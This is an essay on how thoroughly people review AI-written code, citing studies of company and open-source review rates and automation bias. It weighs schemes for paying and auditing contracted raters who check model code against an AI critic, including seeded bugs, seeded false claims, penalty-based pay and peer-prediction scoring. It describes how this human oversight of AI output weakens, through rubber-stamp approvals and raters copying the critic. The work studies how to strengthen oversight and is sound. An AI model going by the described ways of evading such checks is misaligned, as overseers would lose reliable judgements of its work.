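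The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, it had about 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and they were reviewing differently.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
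| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI | About 19% | About 84% |

The shares and the growth in volume together imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but her approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention for detailed reviews, and to have approved the rest without comment or left it to the AI. Some of the approvals without comment may have been more careful than they look, since a reviewer can read the code closely and find no problems.

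The target may not have caused the change. He and colleagues could tie only a small rise in output to the date the target was announced. Most of the increase came as individual developers started using AI and then used it more. The company also introduced AI review with automatic approval, so for some changes no reviewer was deciding how carefully to check. The target rewarded merged changes and not the faults that reviewers caught, the kind of incentive Holmstrom and Milgrom warned about. But the study can't separate the target's effect from the effect of the volume of code.

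People who did review AI-written changes gave them extra attention. After the announcement, these changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Both comparisons adjust for the size of the change. If reviewers had come to trust AI code blindly, they should have approved it faster.

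The company found no surge in visible faults. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were not significantly more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or the old reviews hadn't caught much. The faults may also still be there. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss defects, incidents and poor maintainability. The /safedir fault wouldn't affect either number until somebody discovered it.

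The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may have had a different experience. But review also seems uneven in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, but the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI use. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people probably caused it. For "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use.

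Maintainers sometimes check outsiders' code less carefully than code from core members. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 67.5% of open-source pull requests made by a person with AI came from contributors who owned none of the code. Most of these AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review. Those from people with little ownership got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, whereas the pattern was reversed for work done without AI. Perhaps newcomers used AI mainly for small, safe changes. If not, maintainers were giving the least scrutiny to the contributors who knew the code least and had the least to lose.

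Other evidence points to more work for reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. He et al. found no such increase at their company. The same paper cites research showing that many AI-written pull requests received no review, and that the people involved were often steering the agent rather than checking its work independently. Both problems can occur in one project if reviewers spend longer on some AI changes and never open others.

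### Does being held responsible reduce deference?

None of these studies varied how responsible people were for the code. The best source of experiments that varied responsibility is research on *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely on an automatic aid instead of looking carefully themselves. This bias includes both missing a problem because the aid didn't report it and following the aid's advice when it is wrong.

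Mosier, Skitka and colleagues asked pilots to fly scenarios in which the automatic systems gave them opportunities to make both kinds of error. Telling pilots that they would be accountable did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors.

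The second result does not establish that feeling responsible makes pilots check more, because conscientious pilots might do both. The first result may also be weak evidence about contractors. Pilots probably feel responsible for a flight whatever an experimenter tells them, so the instruction might have added nothing. A similar instruction could have more effect on a rater who has been told almost nothing about the project.

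Other experiments by the same researchers were more encouraging. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested accountability as a remedy in two groups of people. In a review of research on accountability, Wilkins cites a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that it can improve performance, but notes that little of this research concerns people working with automation. Accountability probably reduces deference in some settings, but a formal threat of consequences can fail if it doesn't make people feel more responsible.

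The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected signals that had never appeared. This is a reason to be cautious when developers say they read every line, since they may sincerely remember a more thorough check than the one they did.

An AI reviewer could also change whom developers feel responsible to. The engineers in Alami et al.'s study felt answerable to the team when colleagues reviewed their code, but mainly to their own professional standards when a language model did. A contractor usually has no lasting team, so she also relies mainly on her own standards, which for some contractors are clearly high. But the engineers were describing their own feelings, and Alami et al. didn't measure whether this change led them to miss more faults.

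### Which findings apply to contracted raters

Raters should narrow their attention much as Tufano and colleagues' participants did, because those participants were also reading unfamiliar code that they would never maintain. If anything, the narrowing is likely to be worse for a rater on a fixed fee. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review took 14 minutes longer on average than those who started from nothing. A rater who could earn $40 an hour on another task would lose more than $9 in that time. She would probably save the time by checking fewer of the critic's comments or by reading less of the code that the critic hadn't mentioned.

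Raters are probably overconfident too, since they hardly ever learn that code they trusted has failed, as developers occasionally do. But a rater didn't ask for the code and doesn't need it to work, so she may find it easier to be suspicious of it than a developer who has spent an hour getting an assistant to produce it.

METR's figures on rejected suggestions are a poor guide to how contracted raters judge code. The developers in its trial could recognise code that broke an unwritten rule of their project, and contractors can't. A vendor that assumed its raters were as demanding as these maintainers would underestimate the number of false approvals for changes to a large repository. The difference should be much smaller for a short, self-contained program, because experience on a project doesn't help anyone notice, for example, that `startswith` compares characters.

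Human review fell at He and colleagues' company, but it can't fall in the same way among raters, because they have to submit a judgement to be paid. A rater can still do the equivalent of approving without comment. The written justification that vendors often require makes this harder to see, because a rater who has run out of time can still write 30 words about clear variable names or reword a point from the critic.

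Using studies of developers to estimate how carefully raters check code is most likely to give too high an estimate when the code belongs to a large project, finding the fault requires knowledge of that project, and the rater loses money by continuing to look. The estimate could be too low when the program is short and the rater earns an hourly wage with no cap on paid time. That rater can take as long as she needs, while a developer checking the same function may be trying to meet a deadline.

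## Which ways of paying and checking raters get more careful judgements?

Hourly pay without a cap, which OpenAI used in its experiment on summaries, lets raters take their time but gives them no reason to spend it looking for bugs. A rater could earn the same wage by leaving the program open and reading the news, so a vendor that pays by the hour still has to find out how raters use their time.

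Cost per correct verdict is a misleading way to compare checks because it makes careless approval look like a bargain. In the earlier example, 40% of programs have a bug, and a rater who searches for 30 minutes is right 91% of the time. At $40 an hour, each correct verdict costs about $22. If she approves every program after a minute, she is right 60% of the time, and each correct verdict costs about $1.11. It makes more sense to compare the cost of each additional correct verdict from searching, about $62 here, with what it is worth to the laboratory.

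### Seeded bugs

An auditor checking an ordinary rating has to search the program for faults. If the vendor has deliberately added a bug, it only needs to check whether the rater reported that bug. A rater's catch rate is the share of these seeded bugs that she reports. A vendor that seeds bugs in 5% of tasks pays about 5% more for each usable rating, because it has to discard the ratings from those tasks.

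Seeding may also make raters more likely to find real bugs, because people often miss things they seldom see. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did.

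A good critic can make bugs rare in the programs it passes, even if they are fairly common in model-written code. Suppose 10% of programs have a bug, and the critic catches 90% of those programs and never raises a false alarm. Only about one in 90 of the programs it passes still has a bug. A rater who has read dozens of these without finding a bug will probably not expect to find one in the next.

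The cause of the effect is still uncertain. People may stop searching sooner or need more convincing before they report something. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect mainly to drifting attention. Simple remedies have mostly failed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and others tried seven, and only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare targets. It also increased false alarms.

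In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the extra targets instead. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, and pointed out the T after each answer, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed very rare.

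But the benefit depended on what the extra displays contained. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. If the extra displays only ever contained one of these letters, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggests that this is because students mainly changed where they looked first, favouring shapes that resembled the more common extra target. They found 76% of targets with the extra displays and 68% without them, but they looked at about the same number of items before deciding that there was no target.

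If raters behave similarly, those whose vendor seeds only off-by-one errors will get better at catching them but will still miss the `startswith` fault. Rarity seems to matter separately for each kind of target. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A vendor could pay more for finding rare, serious faults. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, although how often a target appeared mattered more than the reward.

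The extra, seeded displays made up a sixth of everything the students saw. Seeding programs in the same proportion would raise the cost of each usable rating by 20%. A vendor could spend that money on second raters instead. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared seeding with second raters in two small laboratory experiments on simplified images, keeping the workload about equal. Either two people searched every image, or one person searched every image plus many extra ones that always contained a target.

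Chen and Howe had hoped to recommend the extra images to a breast-screening service, but decided they couldn't because there was no convincing evidence that the images made people better at telling when a target was present. People found more targets with them, but probably also raised more false alarms. Suppose a code rater goes from catching 80% of bugs and wrongly faulting 20% of sound programs to catching 90% and wrongly faulting 34%. By the standard measure of sensitivity, which compares the two rates, she hasn't improved, only become readier to report a bug. A vendor that scored her on seeded bugs alone would think she had improved, so it also needs to include programs known to be sound. False alarms may be less of a problem for code, since a rater can often run the program to see whether she is right.

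Seeded bugs also have to resemble natural faults, or the catch rate will be a poor measure of how well raters find faults in ordinary work. They can be too obvious or, like OpenAI's inserted bugs, harder to find than natural ones. A vendor could reuse faults found in real model output, but these would include only faults that people are able to catch. The vendor also needs a steady supply of new seeded programs, because raters who share a group chat can warn each other about ones they have seen.

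Airports already check baggage screeners this way. Becker and colleagues describe a system, mandatory in many countries, that projects pictures of guns or explosives into the X-ray images of travellers' bags. Screeners learn immediately when they have caught a fake item, and must retrain if their monthly performance falls below a set standard.

### Seeded false claims

To test deference, a vendor can add a false claim to the critique. For the /safedir function, the critique might say that `abspath` leaves ".." in the path. A rater who tries /safedir/../etc/passwd will see that this is wrong. The other way to apply Yin and colleagues' proposal is to delete a true claim, which tests whether the rater looks for problems the critique doesn't mention. The vendor needs both tests, because a rater can check every claim in the critique without looking for anything else. She could also pass the false-claim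 test by rejecting every claim, so the vendor has to count how many true claims she keeps.

A vendor needs many false claims to judge one rater. The table shows how often it would make a mistake when trying to separate raters who catch 60% of false claims from those who catch 80%.

| False claims seeded | Number she must catch to pass | 60% rater passes | 80% rater fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
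| 10 | 7 | 38% | 12% |
| 30 | 22 | 9% | 13% |
| 100 | 71 | 1% | 1% |

If the vendor puts a false claim in 5% of tasks, a rater needs 600 tasks to see 30 false claims. At half an hour a task, that takes 300 hours, and many contractors will have left by then. The vendor can compare pay schemes much sooner by pooling results across raters. With about 80 false claims under each scheme, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catching 60% and 80% of them, at the usual significance level. A hundred raters on each scheme would together see that many after 16 tasks each.

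### Paying raters to admit doubt

A vendor that has some tasks with known answers can choose how to pay for them. The scale that Wen and colleagues used for programs rewarded raters who claimed to be certain, even if they were guessing. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a payment rule that discourages guessing. Their example hides three questions with known answers among the other questions. A worker's reward starts at 10 cents and doubles for each known-answer question she gets right, but a wrong answer to any of them reduces it to zero. If she chooses "I'm not sure", the reward stays the same.

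Suppose a right answer doubles a rater's reward, a wrong answer reduces it to zero, and skipping the question leaves it unchanged. If she has probability p of being right, answering multiplies her expected reward by 2p, so she should answer only when p is above a half. A vendor that wants answers only above confidence T can multiply the reward by 1/T for each right answer, because answering then multiplies the expected reward by p/T, which is more than 1 only if p is above T. Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule can both encourage this behaviour and pay the minimum to someone whose every attempted answer is wrong.

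A threshold of 50% would be useless for a verdict of "correct" or "faulty", because a coin toss is right half the time. With the threshold T at 75% and a top reward of $64, the reward starts at $27 and rises to $36, $48 and $64. Someone who guesses every time earns $8 on average, less than the $27 they would keep by skipping everything.

Shah and Zhou tested the rule in nine experiments on Mechanical Turk, with tasks such as labelling images and transcribing speech. Workers paid under the rule made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than workers paid a fixed amount per correct answer, at a similar or lower total cost. In the five multiple-choice tasks, their majority votes also usually had fewer errors, often half as many or fewer. This is fairly direct evidence that the rule makes correct answers cheaper, but only workers paid under it could say they were unsure, so some of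 the benefit may have come from that option instead of the payment. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary, partly because workers had little time to understand the rules.

The rule encourages honesty more than effort. Suppose a rater with $27 at stake is 60% sure about a program, and 20 more minutes would make her 90% sure. If she skips, she keeps the $27. If she spends the 20 minutes and then answers, she expects $32.40, but her time costs her $13.33 at $40 an hour. She therefore does better financially by skipping, even if she knows this is one of the checked programs. The laboratory at least learns which programs need another look, though they will often be the difficult ones it most wanted a person to judge.

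Losing everything for one mistake is also harsh when each task takes half an hour. A rater who is right 80% of the time and answers all three checked questions gets nothing in 49% of cases. A vendor could soften this by paying a base wage and applying the rule only to a bonus.

A critic can also give raters a financial reason to copy its verdicts. If it is right 80% of the time and T is 75%, a rater earns more by copying it than by skipping. Raising T to 85% reverses this. But if the critic is right 98% of the time, T has to be above 98%, and few raters will ever be that sure of a verdict they reached themselves.

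### Paying raters for agreeing

Many ratings have no known answer. *Peer prediction* pays a rater according to how well her answers predict those of other raters. Simply paying for agreement would reward everyone for approving every program, so a common version subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

score = agreement on the same program − agreement between answers to different programs

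Suppose half of all programs are faulty, and two raters are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. They agree on 68% of programs, while one rater's verdict on one program matches the other's verdict on a different program 50% of the time. The vendor subtracts the second rate from the first, which gives each rater a score of 0.18. Two raters who approve everything score zero, because their verdicts always match in both comparisons.

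This scoring fails when both raters use the same critic. If both copy it, they always agree with each other on any given program, and they score 0.50 if the critic marks half of the programs as faulty. Copying pays nearly three times as well as checking, and raters can do it without any contact with each other.

To fix this, *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the company get its own answers from a model and make both comparisons only between tasks on which that model gave the same answer. Two raters who copy a critic then match just as often on different programs as on the same one, so they score zero. The table assumes a critic that is right 80% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of the raters'.

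| | Ordinary score | Score with the repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both raters check | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Both copy the critic | 0.50 | 0 |
| One copies and the other checks | 0.18 | 0 |

This correction should suit a laboratory that supplies the critic, since the laboratory knows exactly what each rater read. It works less well if raters secretly consult a different model. In two datasets of subjective labels, Zhang and colleagues found that, after correcting for the model's known answer, people's answers still agreed with each other more than separate answers from the same model did. That was enough to identify simulated cheats who copied a model or answered at random on some tasks, but not to catch someone who did the work and then strategically combined their answer with the model's.

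This remedy also works less well as critics improve. If the critic in the example is right 98% of the time, two raters who check honestly score only about 0.01, which leaves very little to reward. The vendor would also pay raters who all miss the /safedir fault for the same reason, because they would agree with each other.

Agreement is harder to score when raters write their own critiques. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a language model to estimate how likely one person's text is, given what another person wrote about the same thing. The method assumes the model predicts people's reports accurately, which the paper calls a strong assumption.

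### A verdict before the critique

A vendor can also require a rater to submit a verdict before she sees the critique, so that she can't copy the critique in her first verdict. OpenAI's pre-filled form showed the critique first.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test of such *cognitive forcing*, meaning design that makes people stop and think. It showed 199 Mechanical Turk workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. The table covers only how well workers identified the ingredient.

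| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forced to stop first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Were right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Were right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing people to pause made them much better at resisting the AI's advice on meals it got wrong, but they still judged those meals less accurately than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and the figures imply that people who had to pause were about five percentage points less accurate when the AI was right. The delay is therefore of almost no use to a company that wants correct answers about meals, though it might still be worthwhile for a laboratory that hires raters to catch a critic's mistakes.

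The three designs didn't differ significantly, so the quickest might do as well as the others. Buçinca and colleagues don't report how long each one took. The whole study averaged 15 minutes for 26 questions, or about 35 seconds each, so a 30-second wait is a large addition. People also tended to like a design less if it led them to do better when the AI was wrong. Only people who enjoy demanding mental work improved significantly on the complete answer, including the replacement ingredient. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, also warns that too much friction can make people perform worse.

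Asking raters for a verdict on code before they read the critique could easily add 10 or 20 minutes, because they have to search the program without help. At $40 an hour, 20 minutes costs $13.33 per program. In return, the laboratory gets an independent verdict to compare with the critic's. A rater on a fixed fee could avoid the work by entering "correct" after a minute and then reading the critique. The vendor can discourage this by scoring her first verdicts on programs with seeded bugs and paying a bonus based on the score.

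Another option is to let the rater see the critique but require proof for each claim she accepts. A line number proves little, because the critic has usually quoted the line already. A failing test is much better evidence, and much harder to fake with a chatbot than a written justification. For the /safedir function, she would submit the path /safedir_backup/keys.txt and show that the function opens it. Even if the critic wrote the test and she only ran it, the failure shows that the fault exists, provided the test's expected result is right.

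This requirement does nothing about bugs that the critic missed. It also makes accepting a claim more work than deleting it, so a tired rater might delete true claims to avoid writing tests. Asking her to justify deletions as well would even out the work, but she would then have less time to search for other bugs. Some faults, such as confusing structure, can't be shown by a failing test.

### Giving raters a developer's stake

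A laboratory could make raters more like developers by employing them as permanent staff, who have a job to protect, time to learn a project and colleagues to ask. The full-time reviewers in *SWE-Cycle* seem to have made few mistakes. But a small team can develop shared tastes that other programmers don't have, and its members may know which model their employer hopes will win.

Whoever pays the raters could also tell them later how the code they approved turned out, or hold back part of their pay until then. This would link false approvals to their consequences, but only for code that somebody uses. If nobody noticed a bug, the approval would look correct, so raters would learn mostly about crashes and other obvious failures. Becker and colleagues' last experiment also gives some reason to doubt this approach, since the extra targets seemed to help partly by making targets appear more common,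 not through feedback alone.

Developers can judge code while they work, which avoids hiring raters. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built Copilot Arena, a free extension for the editor Visual Studio Code that shows two models' suggestions at once, in random order. Developers press Tab to accept the top one or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, which counts as a vote. They were not paid but got free access to leading models. In three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes.

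These developers chose code that they meant to use, for real tasks in 103 programming languages. The resulting ranking of ten models barely correlated with most standard coding tests (0.1 or less) but correlated more strongly with a ranking from public votes on coding conversations (0.62). Chi and colleagues conclude that people's votes reflect something the tests don't measure. But the developers could also have missed faults that the tests catch. The median developer took seven seconds to choose, which is enough to notice that a suggestion doesn't fit but hardly enough to find a subtle bug.

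The votes also cover only a small, non-random share of suggestions. The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions, about 390 for each vote. Developers who liked neither option just kept typing, so the ranking leaves out cases where both models did badly. They also voted less when suggestions arrived slowly, so Chi and colleagues paired models partly by speed, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. Because developers could keep their code private, a laboratory using such votes couldn't always check whether the chosen suggestion worked.

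Chi and colleagues suggest also measuring whether accepted code stays in the project. Deleting the /safedir function an hour after accepting it would then count against the model that wrote it, but if the developer never noticed the fault, the function would count in the model's favour for as long as it stayed there.
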